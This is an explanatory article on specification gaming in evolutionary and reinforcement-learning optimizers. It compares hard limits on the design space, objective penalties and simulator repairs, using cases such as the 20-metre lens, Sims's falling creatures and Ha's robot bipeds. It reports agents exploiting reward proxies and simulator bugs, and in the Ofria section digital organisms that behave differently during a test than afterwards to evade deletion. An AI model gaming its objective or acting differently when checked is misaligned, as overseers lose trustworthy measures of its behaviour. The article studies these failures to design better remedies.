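# Restricting the design space versus refining the objective in open-ended optimization

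## Objectives, design spaces and the ways an optimizer exploits them

An optimizer is a program that searches a large set of possible designs for the one with the best score. Engineers use optimizers to shape lenses, tune the gait of robots, repair software and train agents that play games, mostly where nobody can work out the best design by hand. The designer has to supply a score (the *objective*) and a set of bodies, programs or behaviours the optimizer can produce (the *design space*). The objective is nearly always a *proxy*, a quantity a computer can measure that stands in for the *true objective*, which is what the designer wants whether or not anyone can measure it.

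An *exploit* is a design that scores well on the proxy and badly on the true objective. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of exploits from researchers who run evolution in computers. The anecdotes are a "greatest hits" selection from 90 submissions, so the paper is good evidence that exploits occur in very different settings but poor evidence of how often they occur. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people come under pressure to optimize it, and an optimizer puts the same pressure on a proxy.

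### Two kinds of optimizer

An evolutionary algorithm works like animal breeding. It keeps a population of candidate designs, scores each one with an objective called the *fitness function*, copies the better ones more often than the worse ones, makes random changes to the copies, and repeats the cycle. Beaulieu, Gagné and Parizeau (2002), in *Lens System Design and Re-Engineering with Evolutionary Algorithms*, used such an algorithm on a contest problem, the design of a four-lens system. Each candidate was a string of 242 bits that encoded fifteen numbers: seven surface curvatures, four glass thicknesses, three gaps between lenses, and the position of the stop, the aperture that limits the light. The algorithm kept a population of 5,000 strings and ran for 1,000 generations. It chose parents in tournaments of three and occasionally swapped segments between two parents or flipped a bit. A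 separate ray-tracing program followed light through each candidate and measured how blurred the image was.

A reinforcement learner improves one agent by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action from its *action space* (the set of actions open to it) and receives a number, the *reward*. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called its *policy*, which the learning algorithm adjusts to raise the expected total reward over an episode, E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]. Reward corresponds to fitness in evolution, and the design space is the set of all behaviours the policy can produce with the available actions. Designers often add smaller rewards along the way to speed up learning, but these can cause problems of their own. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent in a boat-racing game that received reward for hitting green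 blocks along the course. The agent went round in circles hitting the same blocks and never finished the race.

### Three sources of exploits

The *evaluator* is the simulator, test suite or sensor that takes a design x and returns measurements m(x). A formula f turns those measurements into a score, and the optimizer searches the design space D for the x that maximizes f(m(x)). The designer cares about a different quantity, the true objective T(x). An exploit is a design with a high f(m(x)) but a low T(x), and the fault can lie in f, m or D.

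A fault in f usually means that the objective omits something. In a block-stacking task that Krakovna and colleagues describe, the designers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent instead flipped the red block over, which raised its bottom face without stacking the blocks. The simulator measured the height correctly, but a fuller objective would also have required the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. The simulated creatures that earned high speed scores by growing tall and falling over exploited a similar omission.

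A fault in m is different, because the formula may be just what the designer intended. Lehman and colleagues describe how William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, hoping to find a new structure like the buckyball, a hollow carbon cage. They scored each arrangement with the physicists' own well-vetted model of the forces between carbon atoms. The algorithm returned an arrangement with very low energy in which all the atoms sat on a single point. The physicists had asked for low energy, but their model gave a meaningless energy for atoms that overlap. They patched the model to prevent this, and the team ran the search again. The new result also had very low energy but violated another physical law, and the physicists then ended the collaboration.

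Then there is D. The four-lens problem dates from the 1990 International Lens Design Conference, where it was a friendly competition under the name "monochromatic quartet". Entrants had to use one type of glass and one wavelength of light, reach a focal length of 100 mm, and make the average blur at three angles as small as they could. The rules set a minimum glass thickness of 2 mm and no maximum. Human entrants never needed one: the eleven best entries fell into two families of sensible-looking lenses, and the organizers concluded that these were probably the best possible. Gagné, Beaulieu and colleagues (2007), in *Human-Competitive Lens System Design with Evolution Strategies*, later gave the problem to an evolutionary algorithm with no ceiling on thickness. Its best system had a blur of 1.67 micrometres, 23% below the 2.18 of the best human entry, and was 23 metres long. One lens in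 it was over 20 metres thick. (Lehman and colleagues, who retell the story, put the margin at a factor of two, which fits the team's second lens problem better than this one.)

One could object that the lens belongs under f, since the objective had no term for size. That is fair. An exploit always needs both a place in the design space and a high score, so the "source" is partly a judgement about where the designer would most naturally have stopped it. The literature draws the lines differently too. Lehman and colleagues file the lens and the carbon atoms together under misspecified fitness functions and keep a separate heading for bugs in simulators and hardware. Krakovna and colleagues count simulator bugs as one more failure of specification, on the ground that the designer made a false assumption about the simulator. The finer division is worth having because each part of the set-up calls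 for its own repair:

- rewrite the objective, which changes f;
- repair the evaluator, which changes m;
- restrict the design space, which changes D.

A designer can often fix the same exploit in more than one way. Punch's team could have left the energy model unchanged and required a minimum distance between atoms. That rule would have excluded the single-point arrangement regardless of its modeled energy. It would have prevented the second violation only if it also depended on atoms being too close together.

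### A thickness limit and a thickness penalty

Rewriting the objective and restricting the design space have different effects in the lens example, though they can look like two ways to state the same goal. A *hard limit* removes designs from the design space, whatever they would score. A *penalty* is a term in the objective that lowers the score of unwanted designs but leaves them available.

Suppose first that the designer uses a penalty, adding w micrometres to the blur score (lower is better) for every metre of glass beyond a 250 mm ceiling. This adds about 20w to the 20-metre lens's score and nothing to that of the best human entry, which has no glass over the ceiling. At w = 0.01, the giant lens scores 1.67 + 0.2 = 1.87 and still beats the human design's 2.18. The break-even point is a little under 0.026. At w = 0.1, the giant lens scores 3.67 and loses, but a lens with one metre of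 excess glass is penalized only 0.1, so it wins if its blur is under 2.08. Whether thick glass still wins therefore depends on how much it can reduce blur, and in 1990 the experts thought that no lens could be sharper than their own entries.

A hard limit requires no such estimate. In their earlier runs, in 2002, Beaulieu and colleagues encoded each thickness so that every possible bit string stood for a value between 2 and 250 mm. The search therefore could not produce a 20-metre lens, however sharp its image. Their best directly evolved system had a blur of 1.9 micrometres, against 2.4 for the best human entry, and its thickest glass measured 174 mm. The team put the improvement at 23%, the same margin that the unlimited search later reached. The two efforts used different algorithms and ray-tracing software, so the match may be partly luck, but there is no sign that the limit reduced sharpness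 much. The limit applied to each thickness and not to total length, and the 2002 system is still about 59 cm long from first surface to image, compared with 34 cm for the best human entry.

A steep enough penalty comes close to a hard limit, as an example in the same paper shows. The contest rules capped image distortion at 1%, and Beaulieu and colleagues enforced this cap through the score. A lens within the cap scored 1/(1 + blur), with the blur in millimetres; a lens above it had that score divided by its distortion in per cent, so 2% distortion halved the score. The penalty was safe because there was a known upper bound on what a lens could gain by exceeding the cap. A good lens already scores about 0.998 and no lens can score more than 1, so hardly any violation could raise a good lens's score, and all the best systems stayed within the cap.

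### When there is no fixed target

The people who set the lens problem knew that they wanted a lens, but *open-ended search* has no single fixed target and keeps producing new kinds of solution. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, contrast it with directed search, in which the score more or less directly translates what the designer wants. In an open-ended system the score, if there is one, is closer to a guess about which pressures will lead to something interesting. Their examples include Tierra, a digital world in which self-copying programs compete for shared memory. Its creator put in one hand-written replicator, and evolution then produced parasites and, later, parasites of those parasites.

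All three remedies are harder to apply in open-ended search, because each relies on someone having a fair idea of what the optimizer will produce. Even for ordinary problems, Lehman and colleagues describe solutions so ridiculous that experts "did not think to exclude or penalize" them. In an open-ended search there may be no expert, because the kind of thing it produces did not exist before. A new term in the objective affects the results only indirectly, and Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to someone regulating an economy. Searches that also invent their own obstacle courses can reach parts of a simulator that nobody has checked. A hard limit may exclude the novelty that the search was run to find, and the dispute over creativity and control starts from this risk.

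A designer may be able to set limits without listing designs. Ecoffet and colleagues propose a test problem in which a search must find as many new robot policies as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. The designer can name this forbidden outcome in advance, even when the policies are unknown. The difficulty is predicting whether a policy will crash before running it, and Ecoffet and colleagues leave open how far that is possible and with what drawbacks.

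### Four measures of a remedy

The disappearance of one exploit is weak evidence that a remedy worked. A better test is whether the exploit returns in another form, as it did with the carbon atoms. Lehman and colleagues also report an experiment by Charles Ofria in which this happened twice. Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving faster replication, so his system tested each mutant in isolation and deleted any that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop replicating when they met the test's fixed inputs, so they passed. When Ofria made the inputs random, like those of the normal environment, the organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up replication only some of the time, which let some pass by chance. The problem ended when Ofria tracked replication rates along each line of descent and removed any organism that would have replicated faster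 than its ancestors.

The second measure is whether the result *held outside the evaluator*. For robots this means the *reality gap*, the difference between a simulation and the world and the loss of performance it causes. Lenses have a similar gap. *Evolutionary Algorithms Applied to Lens Design* (Thibault, Gagné and colleagues, 2005) compared an evolved lens for a real imaging job with one that professional designers had made in about 40 hours. The job set firm limits on length, diameter and number of elements, and no giant lens appeared. Before manufacturing errors were considered, the evolved design was better by a factor of almost two. The team then simulated 20 builds of each design with small random manufacturing errors. The average blur grew by 300% for the experts' lens and by 850% for the evolved one, which lost its advantage. The objective had not accounted for these errors, and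 size limits could not have caught the problem. Thibault and colleagues therefore suggest making tolerance to such errors a criterion of the search.

Any restriction can also exclude good designs. Ruling out the 20-metre lens was no loss, but the quartet's rules also barred systems that combine lenses with mirrors, and one such system scores significantly better than any design that follows the rule. Losses like this are easy to overlook because the excluded designs never appear in the optimizer's output. Swarm-robotics researchers describe this trade-off between losing good designs and getting more predictable results in terms of bias and variance.

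The last question is whether the remedy *held as the optimizer grew stronger*. Krakovna and colleagues warn that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate exploit, while a poorer one misses it and settles on something closer to what the designer intended. Gagné and colleagues saw this effect when they ran two algorithms on the quartet, both without a limit on thickness. The lighter one used less than a tenth of the computing time and produced a lens much like one of the two human families, with a blur that would have placed it near the middle of the 1990 rankings. The heavier one produced the 23-metre system. Anyone who had tried only the lighter algorithm would have concluded that the problem needed no thickness limit.

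## Simulated creatures that fell over instead of walking

In 1994 Karl Sims, a computer-graphics researcher at the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines, evolved virtual creatures that swam, walked and jumped in a simulated physical world. Earlier researchers had evolved controllers for stick figures drawn by hand, but Sims let the search produce the bodies too. Each creature was made of rectangular blocks connected by joints. Its *morphology* (the shape and structure of its body) evolved together with a network that read sensors in the blocks and set the forces at the joints. The genetic description could gain new parts during the run, and it could refer back to itself, so one instruction for a leg segment might grow into a long leg or several legs.

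The search had a very large design space with few rules. Sims discarded creatures with more than a set number of blocks, and creatures whose blocks still overlapped after a short simulation meant to push them apart, by giving them a fitness of zero. Neither rule concerned height, but both worked as hard limits rather than penalties, because a creature that broke one got zero however well it moved.

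### Falling as a way to travel

Sims scored land creatures on their average ground velocity over ten simulated seconds, hoping they would evolve limbs or snake-like motion. Lehman and colleagues report that the early runs instead produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over, some of which somersaulted to keep moving forward.

Height helped because a taller body travels further when it falls. When a uniform pole of length L metres topples about a fixed foot, its centre of mass moves L/2 sideways. Over ten seconds that gives an average speed of L/20 metres per second, or 5 cm/s for a one-metre pole and 50 cm/s for a ten-metre pole, without any use of joints. The top of a taller pole also hits the ground faster, at √(3gL), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. This is about 5 m/s for the short pole and 17 m/s for the long one, and a somersault turns some of that speed into extra distance.

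Sims capped each joint's strength in proportion to the cross-section of the blocks it connected, while a block's mass grew with its volume. Doubling every dimension of a creature therefore made it four times as strong but eight times as heavy. Walking was harder for larger creatures, although their size helped them move by falling.

Sims fixed the problem by letting each body settle before scoring began. The simulation first ran without friction or joint forces until the centre of mass stopped sinking, so a pole-like creature that toppled during this period earned nothing for the fall. Turning off friction presumably mattered because a creature could otherwise have braced itself on splayed legs and fallen after scoring began.

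The repair changed the conditions under which the simulator measured speed, so it belongs with repairs to the evaluator. It left the speed formula alone and did not forbid tall bodies. Because it targeted the stored energy that every kind of fall depends on, Sims did not have to list the shapes that might fall. In principle it left one gap, because a body can settle in a stable position that is not its lowest one. A tower on a broad base, for example, would stay upright and could push itself over once scoring began. Sims described no such creature among the later walkers, which shuffled, hobbled, crawled like inchworms or rocked themselves forward by wagging an appendage.

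Creatures in the water simulation couldn't fall because there was no gravity, but they could still score well from a single push at the start, so Sims changed the objective. He gave more weight to speed in the final phase of the trial than at the beginning, and he used the greatest distance from the starting point in the score, which favoured swimming straight over circling. The same weighting would have worked less well on land, because a taller creature takes longer to fall, so more of its movement would have come in the later, more heavily weighted seconds.

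### A starting line that depends on height

Sims also ran contests in which two creatures competed for a cube. Each contest lasted eight simulated seconds, and the score depended on how close each creature was to the cube at the end. If d₁ and d₂ are the final distances, the first creature's fitness was

f₁ = 1 + (d₂ − d₁)/(d₁ + d₂).

A creature that finished half a metre from the cube scored 1.5 if its opponent finished one and a half metres away, and the opponent scored 0.5. When scoring, Sims shortened the distance further for a creature that reached around the cube. A tall body could do well by falling onto the cube, a strategy that Sims called inelegant.

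Sims again let the bodies settle beforehand, and also restricted where they could start. An invisible plane sloped up and away from the cube on each side. Sims slid each creature forward under its plane until it touched both the plane and the ground, so taller creatures had to start further back.

The effect on a falling pole depends on the slope. Suppose the plane meets the ground at a line in front of the cube and rises at an angle θ. A pole of height h has to stand h/tan θ behind the line. If it falls towards the cube, its tip lands h/tan θ − h behind the line. At 45 degrees this distance is zero, so a one-metre pole and a five-metre pole both land with their tips on the line. With a shallower slope the taller pole falls further short of the line, and with a steeper slope it lands further past it.

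This rule allowed creatures of any height but prevented tall ones from starting close, regardless of how they would have scored. It was a hard limit on starting position, determined by each creature's morphology, although people sometimes describe it as a limit on height. Sims did not have to guess how tall was too tall, as he would have with a fixed height limit.

The rule pushed back every tall creature, including those that could walk. One of the larger creatures could carry the cube away but tended to lose to faster opponents, possibly in part because it had farther to travel. The rule also measured height only at the start, so a creature could still gain reach by unfolding. Some creatures did reach the cube by stretching out as they fell forward onto it. Others crawled or rolled towards it, and the overall winner had two arms and whisked the cube from one to the other.

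### Two ways to score a jump

Peter Krcah of Charles University in Prague later bred creatures to jump as high as possible, and tried to stop an exploit by rewriting the objective. According to Lehman and colleagues, he originally scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached during the test. Most results were the jumpers he wanted, about 15 cm tall and able to jump about 7 cm off the ground. But the search occasionally produced a tall tower that scored well by standing still.

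Krcah then scored the height reached by whichever block had been lowest at the start. A motionless tower now scored nothing, since its lowest block stayed on the ground. Some of the new creatures were extremely tall and scored almost ten times as well as before. Krcah watched them and found that they were somersaulting instead of jumping. They had a few large blocks at the top of a long thin pole, and they kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and flipped over so that the foot ended up in the air.

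The numbers are easy to reproduce with a simplified body. This body is a 70 cm pole of negligible weight with a 9 kg head at the top and a 1 kg foot at the bottom, both treated as points. The comparison is a genuine jumper that is 15 cm tall, has its centre of gravity at mid-height and jumps 7 cm.

| Score | Genuine jumper | Pole standing still | Pole turned upside down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest height of the centre of gravity | 14.5 cm | 63 cm | 63 cm |
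| Greatest height of the block that started lowest | 7 cm | 0 cm | 70 cm |
| Greatest rise of the centre of gravity above its start | 7 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm |

Gravity supplies nearly all the energy for the somersault. The head loses about 62 joules of potential energy as it falls, and lifting the foot takes about 7. The creature only has to kick. A longer pole earns a higher score.

Krcah is not known to have tried the objective in the last row of the table. It would not reward the tower or the somersault, because neither raises the centre of gravity above its starting height. It could still be exploited by a long creature that started folded up, which could score by unfolding and standing without its feet leaving the ground.

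Limiting height would have worked little better. A flipped pole can score roughly its own length, so even a 15 cm pole could score about 15 cm on the lowest-block measure, about twice the genuine jumper's 7 cm. A limit low enough to keep the somersault's score below 7 cm would also have excluded the 15 cm creatures that really jumped. Limits on body dimensions can work well for other tasks, but here the useful designs and the exploits overlapped in height.

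### Extra score terms that shaped the body

A richer objective can do more than block exploits. In *Emergent Morphology*, Ventrella evolved animated creatures to travel as far as they could within a limited life span, and singled out one body part, the head, for special treatment. Three terms joined the score for distance: a reward for the head's average height, a penalty for the length of the path it traced, and a penalty for hitting the ground with it. In simplified form the score was

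S = D + aH − bP − cC,

where D is the distance travelled, H the height of the head, P the length of its path and C the force of its collisions. Ventrella held the weight on distance constant and tried different values of a, b and c on populations of 100 creatures.

Without these terms, some creatures swung their heads wildly to shift their weight, and others used the head as a third foot. When Ventrella penalized rapid movement and collisions, the rest of the body tended to evolve to keep the head steady as well as move the creature. The reward for height produced more upright postures, including some almost human figures supported by a large kangaroo-like tail as well as two legs. The creatures had no sense of balance, so they could hardly have walked on two legs for long.

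A hard limit could have forbidden the head from touching the ground, but a head just above the ground would have satisfied it as well as a head held high. The height term rewarded every small increase in head height, which guided the search towards creatures that held their heads higher.

*Emergent Morphology* reports that the weights needed several rounds of tuning before the results were satisfactory, and that the population stopped moving altogether when the weight on head movement, b, was too large. If a creature's head travels k metres for every metre the body covers, moving one metre adds 1 − bk to the score, ignoring the other terms. When the head bobs enough to travel twice as far as the body, any b above 0.5 makes standing still the better choice. Even a perfectly steady head has to travel with the body, so k cannot fall much below 1 and a large enough b always leads to immobility.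 The right weight also depended on the physical model, the number of joints and the length of the test, so a value that worked in one experiment could fail in the next.

The extra terms also left everything they did not cover unconstrained. One population under pressure to hold the head high produced a six-legged, roughly horse-shaped creature that moved sideways like a crab. Another creature travelled backwards. Neither was really an exploit, since Ventrella had rewarded distance without specifying a direction.

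### Energy from errors in the simulator

The falling creatures obeyed the simulated laws of physics, but other creatures gained energy because the simulator applied those laws inaccurately. Some of Sims's swimmers moved through the water at high speed by quickly twitching small body parts. Lehman and colleagues trace this to the simulator's use of Euler's method, which advances motion in small steps and assumes velocity and force stay constant within each step.

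The error is much larger for fast movements than for slow ones. For a part that swings back and forth like a weight on a spring, each Euler step multiplies the energy by 1 + (hω)², where h is the step length and ω is 2π times the number of swings per second. With steps of a thousandth of a second, a part that swings once a second gains about 4% in energy each second, which water resistance can easily absorb. If the part swings ten times a second, its energy grows about fiftyfold each second. Scoring creatures on speed therefore favoured small, fast twitches.

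Sims's jumpers benefited from a different error, a fault in the collision code that threw a creature into the air when two parts of its body struck each other corner to corner in a certain way. Adding a term to the objective would have been an awkward remedy for either problem, because real animals also move quickly and have body parts that touch. Sims repaired the simulator instead. The published version used a more accurate method that estimated its own error and shortened its steps when necessary. It also went back and took a smaller step when blocks sank too far into each other. Sims warned that evolving creatures would inevitably find any remaining energy leak, and that using them to debug a simulator was amusing but not very practical. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies*, which covers later efforts to replicate Sims's results on ordinary PCs, points out deficiencies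 in ready-made physics engines too.

Simplifying the simulator can remove whole classes of exploit, but it can also rule out legitimate ways of moving. Hornby and Pollack evolved creatures made of sticks in a simulator that assumed a stable pose at every time step. This prevented the creatures from exploiting momentum, but also from running or jumping.

Nick Cheney and colleagues ran into a simulator fault that depended on body size. In *Unshackling Evolution* (Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues, 2013), they evolved robots from a grid of soft cubes, some of which swelled and shrank like muscle. They scored most robots on how far the centre of mass moved over ten cycles of swelling. To save computing time, the simulator set its time step by the number of cubes, with shorter steps for large bodies because they were assumed to be less stable. Lehman and colleagues describe robots that evolved down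 to only a few cubes and so received long steps. Their lowest cubes sank into the ground between steps, before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cubes out with a strong upward force, and the robots used this extra energy to vibrate their way across the ground.

If the simulated ground acts like a spring, the energy it can return grows with the square of how deep a cube sinks into it. A cube moving at 1 m/s sinks up to 1 mm in a 1 ms time step and up to 0.1 mm in a 0.1 ms step, so the shorter step cuts the energy the simulation wrongly adds by a factor of about 100.

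Cheney's team simultaneously increased the damping on contact with the ground, altered the time-step calculation to reduce sinking, and raised the minimum robot size. The first two changes corrected the simulator used to evaluate the robots, while the third was a hard limit on their design. The team raised an existing minimum, so the limit in place before the exploit appeared had been too low. The higher minimum kept robots away from the sizes at which the simulator was least accurate, but it also excluded small robots that moved without exploiting its errors. The altered time step addressed the cause, and a sufficiently accurate calculation would have made the higher minimum unnecessary.

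An objective can also push a search towards such a weak spot. In one set of runs, Cheney and colleagues multiplied each robot's distance score by 1 minus the fraction of the grid it filled. A robot of 400 cubes out of 1,000 kept 60% of its score, while one of ten cubes kept 99%. The penalty was meant to resemble the burden of carrying extra weight and is sensible in an accurate simulator, but in the unrepaired simulator it would have given tiny robots a further advantage.

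Lehman and colleagues report the three changes as a single patch, so their account does not show whether one of them would have been enough. Their collection also can't be used to estimate how often any remedy fails, because it consists of first-hand anecdotes chosen for their interest. Repairs that worked at once make less interesting stories, so failed repairs are probably overrepresented. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers to find out how common such surprises are, and note that published papers usually present the final successful experiment as though it had been the only one.

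### A hard limit that depended on a test

Charles Ofria wanted to study how digital organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations. The organisms could also evolve to perform computing tasks, which earned them faster execution of their code and so faster replication. To keep this second effect out of the results, Ofria imposed a hard limit from the beginning, testing the organisms and deleting those that replicated faster than their parents. Discover (2005), a popular science magazine, described the same deletion rule 13 years before the collection appeared. This makes a later embellishment less likely, although both accounts depend on Ofria.

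The rule was strict, but it could act only on what the test measured. Random inputs removed the cue that had prompted organisms to stop replicating, but organisms that performed the rewarded tasks only some of the time could still pass the test.

One test could not stop this, because a mutant that performs a task only some of the time can pass by chance. Suppose a mutant performs a task with probability p at each opportunity, and the test catches it only if it performs the task during the test. It passes with probability 1 − p, and afterwards gets the task's benefit a fraction p of the time. At p = 0.5, half of such mutants pass. Ten independent tests would let through only about one in a thousand of them, but a mutant with p = 0.1 would still pass all ten 35% of the time and keep a smaller advantage. More testing would have favoured mutants that performed the tasks less often, but would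 not have eliminated them.

The lasting fix tracked replication rates along each line of descent. It kept the deletion rule but changed the measurement that the rule used. The system now measured the replication that Ofria wanted to hold constant, so an organism could no longer behave one way during a test and another afterwards.

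## A walking robot allowed to change its body within fixed bounds

A designer can build a limit on body dimensions into the numbers that describe the body, so the limit doesn't need a test like the one Ofria's organisms evaded. Ha (2018) did this with simulated walking robots in *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design*. Each robot learned its policy and its body together, and every adjustable dimension had to stay within 75% of its original value.

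The robots came from standard test problems in which the body is normally fixed. The Ant has four legs and walks on flat ground. The biped has a head on two legs, each with an upper and a lower part, and crosses randomly generated terrain. The easy version of this terrain is nearly flat, and the hard version has obstacles, hills and pits.

### One search for policy and body

Ha put the policy's weights and the body's dimensions into a single list of numbers, w. The biped's policy is a small neural network with about 2,800 weights, and its body adds only eight numbers: a length and a width for each of the four leg parts. The Ant's policy has about 4,200 weights, and its body adds 36 numbers. The motors and material densities stayed fixed.

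The search kept a normal distribution for every number in the list, with a mean μ and a spread σ. Each generation had four steps:

1. Draw 192 complete lists from the distributions.
2. Build the body each list describes and run its policy in 16 trials with different random seeds.
3. Average the total rewards of the 16 trials to get a score, R(w).
4. Adjust every μ and σ so that lists like the high-scoring ones become more likely.

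The mean of the j-th number is adjusted in proportion to the average of R(w)(w_j − μ_j)/σ_j² over the 192 lists. If lists with a longer front leg tend to score higher, this average tends to be positive and the mean length increases. The same rule applies to leg lengths and policy weights.

According to the online version of *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design* (Ha, 2018), the program multiplies each original body dimension by 1 + 0.75 tanh(w_k), where w_k is a number chosen by the search. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, the multiplier stays between 0.25 and 1.75 whatever the value of w_k. A biped's leg part, originally 34 units long, can therefore be anywhere from 8.5 to 59.5 units long. The lens encoding has the same kind of hard limit built in.

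### Scores over ten runs

Ha repeated every experiment ten times. The table gives the mean score and the standard deviation across runs.

| Task | Original body | Learned body |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3139 ± 189 | 5267 ± 631 |
| Biped, easy terrain | 345 ± 1.3 | 354 ± 2.2 |
| Biped, hard terrain | 300 ± 11.9 | 326 ± 12.7 |

The Ant's score rose 68% with a learned body, and its worst run with one (4427) beat its best run with the original body (3447). The biped had less room to improve on easy terrain. On hard terrain, nine of the ten learned bodies beat every run with the original body, but the tenth scored 292, below the original body's average.

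Learning the body also saved time. In the run that Ha describes in detail, the biped with a learnable body solved the hard course in under 1,400 generations, or about 12 hours on a 96-core machine. With the original body, it took just under 4,600 generations and 40 hours. At 3,072 trials per generation, that is about 4 million trials versus 14 million. This compares one run of each kind, but it shows that a larger design space can make a search faster. Presumably a policy for crossing pits is easier to find when the legs can grow.

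### The biped that fell to the exit

Ha also tried the search without bounds and put the results in a "Bloopers" section of the project's web page. Early in learning, the search usually produced longer rear legs, which let the robot tumble further down the course and collect more reward. He then replaced the multiplier with exp(w_k), which is always positive but has no upper bound. With this change, the search more easily found an extremely tall biped that fell over once and landed at or near the exit. The same strategy had appeared in Sims's creatures in 1994, with a different optimizer and simulator.

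The two multipliers are similar for small values of w_k but very different for large ones. At w_k = 3, the bounded multiplier is 1.75 and the unbounded, exponential one is 20. The biped's legs were originally 68 units long, so the exponential multiplier would make them almost 1,400 units long. The bounds prevent the exploit by limiting the legs to 119 units, so a fall can carry the head forward only about that far.

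The evidence for what happens without bounds is limited. Ha presents the bloopers as negative results and gives no scores, dimensions or number of runs. The bloopers show that this optimizer could reach the exploit, but not how often it would.

### Leg widths at the lower bound

A limit is *binding* when the best design lies on it and would change if the limit moved. In the detailed run on easy terrain, the biped's upper leg parts shrank from 8.0 to 2.0 units wide, and the lower ones from 6.4 to 1.6. All four widths ended at 25% of the original, the lowest value the bounds permit. Half of the Ant's leg-part lengths grew to between 168% and 174% of the original, close to the maximum of 175%.

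Suppose S(b) is the best score a biped can reach with legs of width b. If the best width lies inside the permitted range, the slope dS/db is zero there, so a small change in width barely affects the score. At the lower bound the slope can be negative, meaning even thinner legs would score higher. The search stopped at 2.0 because that was the lower bound. With a bound of 50% it would probably have stopped at 4.0, and with 90% it might have stopped at 0.8.

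Ha said the bound was meant to preserve the sign and direction of each part, and so the intended structure of the body. Any bound below 100% would have done that. Choosing 75% therefore determined part of the "learned" design, although there is no reason specific to legs or walking to prefer that number.

A binding limit is also a sign that the score is missing something. Thin legs are light, and neither the reward nor the simulator accounted for bending or breaking. Ha suggests that design firms could add material strength and safety factors to the simulation. The best width might then fall inside the range, and the exact bound would matter much less. Alternatively, the designer could choose a bound with a physical meaning, such as the thinnest leg a workshop can make. The upper limit on lens thickness was not binding, since the best design stayed well below it.

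The pattern did not hold in every run, and which bounds mattered depended on the terrain. In another run on easy terrain, the biped grew a short, thick lower part on its rear leg. In the detailed run on hard terrain, one lower leg part widened to 10.0 units, which apparently helped with stability, and two of the lengths ended within a unit of the 59.5 upper limit.

### A reward for smaller legs

Ha also changed the objective, to see whether the biped could manage with less material. During training he multiplied the reward by

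1 + log(original leg area / new leg area).

The multiplier is 1 for legs of the original size and, using natural logarithms, 1.69 for legs with half the area. Because it multiplies the walking reward instead of adding to it, a robot that earns nothing for walking gets a total reward of zero, however small its legs are.

On easy terrain, the search without this term had already cut leg area to 33% of the original, with a score of 359. With the term, leg area fell to 8% and the ordinary score to 323. The smaller legs still scored higher under the new objective, at about 1,140 (323 × 3.53) compared with about 760 (359 × 2.11). Over ten runs, the average ordinary score was 330, below the original body's 345.

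The hard course required bigger legs, and the search settled on 27% of the original area, with a score of 312. All the widths were at or near the lower bound, and the lengths were about as short as the obstacles allowed. This design earns about 720 points under the new objective. Legs with 8% of the original area would have earned more if they had scored above about 204 on the course, so the result suggests that the search found no such walker. The reward term let the search find a different compromise for each course, whereas a fixed limit on area would have required Ha to know in advance how much leg area each course required.

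The bounds applied throughout and still shaped the result. With every length and width at its minimum, leg area is 6.25% of the original, so the 8% design was close to the smallest the bounds allowed. The logarithm has no upper limit, so without bounds the reward for shrinking the legs would have kept growing.

The area term would not have stopped the falling giant either. A leg 20 times as long and one-fortieth as wide has half the original area, so the term would reward it. Ha reports no run with the area term and no bounds, but the arithmetic suggests that the bounds kept the robot from becoming a falling giant, while the area term favored legs with less area among the designs the bounds allowed.

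### What the bounds leave out

Ha says the main limitation is that the method can only adjust an existing body, while Sims's search could invent new ones. This is partly because of the 75% range, but also because the eight leg dimensions can describe only a robot with two legs of two parts each, so even the giant that fell to the exit was a biped.

Ha defends the restriction with the example of a game designer who needs a two-legged character. A large rolling ball would easily beat the best walker, but the designer couldn't use it. Here the fixed body plan enforces part of the designer's true objective that the reward omits. A designer who only wanted something to cross the terrain might consider ruling out the ball a real drawback.

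Bounds also do little to prevent bad behaviour by bodies that stay within them. In *Jointly Learning to Construct and Control Agents using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Schaff, Yunis and colleagues (2018) kept the standard body plans and limited the length and radius of each part to a range, to approximate what a workshop could build. They rewarded forward progress and staying upright, and penalised motor effort and joints at their limits. On a five-degree slope, seven of eight Ant runs ended with the robot balancing on the spot, and the search moved towards large bodies that could balance with little energy.

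These robots scored badly even on the proxy, so the search had failed rather than exploited the proxy. Schaff and colleagues fixed this by changing the objective. They halved the reward for staying upright during training, and all eight runs then learned to climb. All eight also beat the comparison methods on the original reward, though the same change might have helped those methods too.

### Limits on bodies that can grow new limbs

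More recent systems let the learner choose the body plan. In *BodyGen* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the learner starts from a simple body, adds or deletes limbs over five steps, sets the dimensions and motor strengths in a sixth, and then controls the finished body. The crawler task begins with four limbs attached to a central part, and each limb can carry at most two more. *Efficient Morphology-Control Co-Design via Stackelberg Proximal Policy Optimization* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same task and gives a maximum depth of four levels. This allows 1 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 29 parts, which matches the maximum Lu and colleagues report. UNIMAL, an earlier system, allowed ten.

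Dai and colleagues also end a crawler's trial if its body rises above 2.0 units, to prevent "unrealistic vertical extensions". The learner can still build a tall body, but it stops earning reward when the trial ends. It therefore gains little by falling forward. The total reward for movement is the distance travelled divided by 0.04, so a fall of two units earns about 50 points, while their crawlers average about 11,000. The team removed the height rule for two staircase tasks. If height is measured from the starting level, a robot on steps of 0.4 units would have broken the rule by the fifth step just by climbing.

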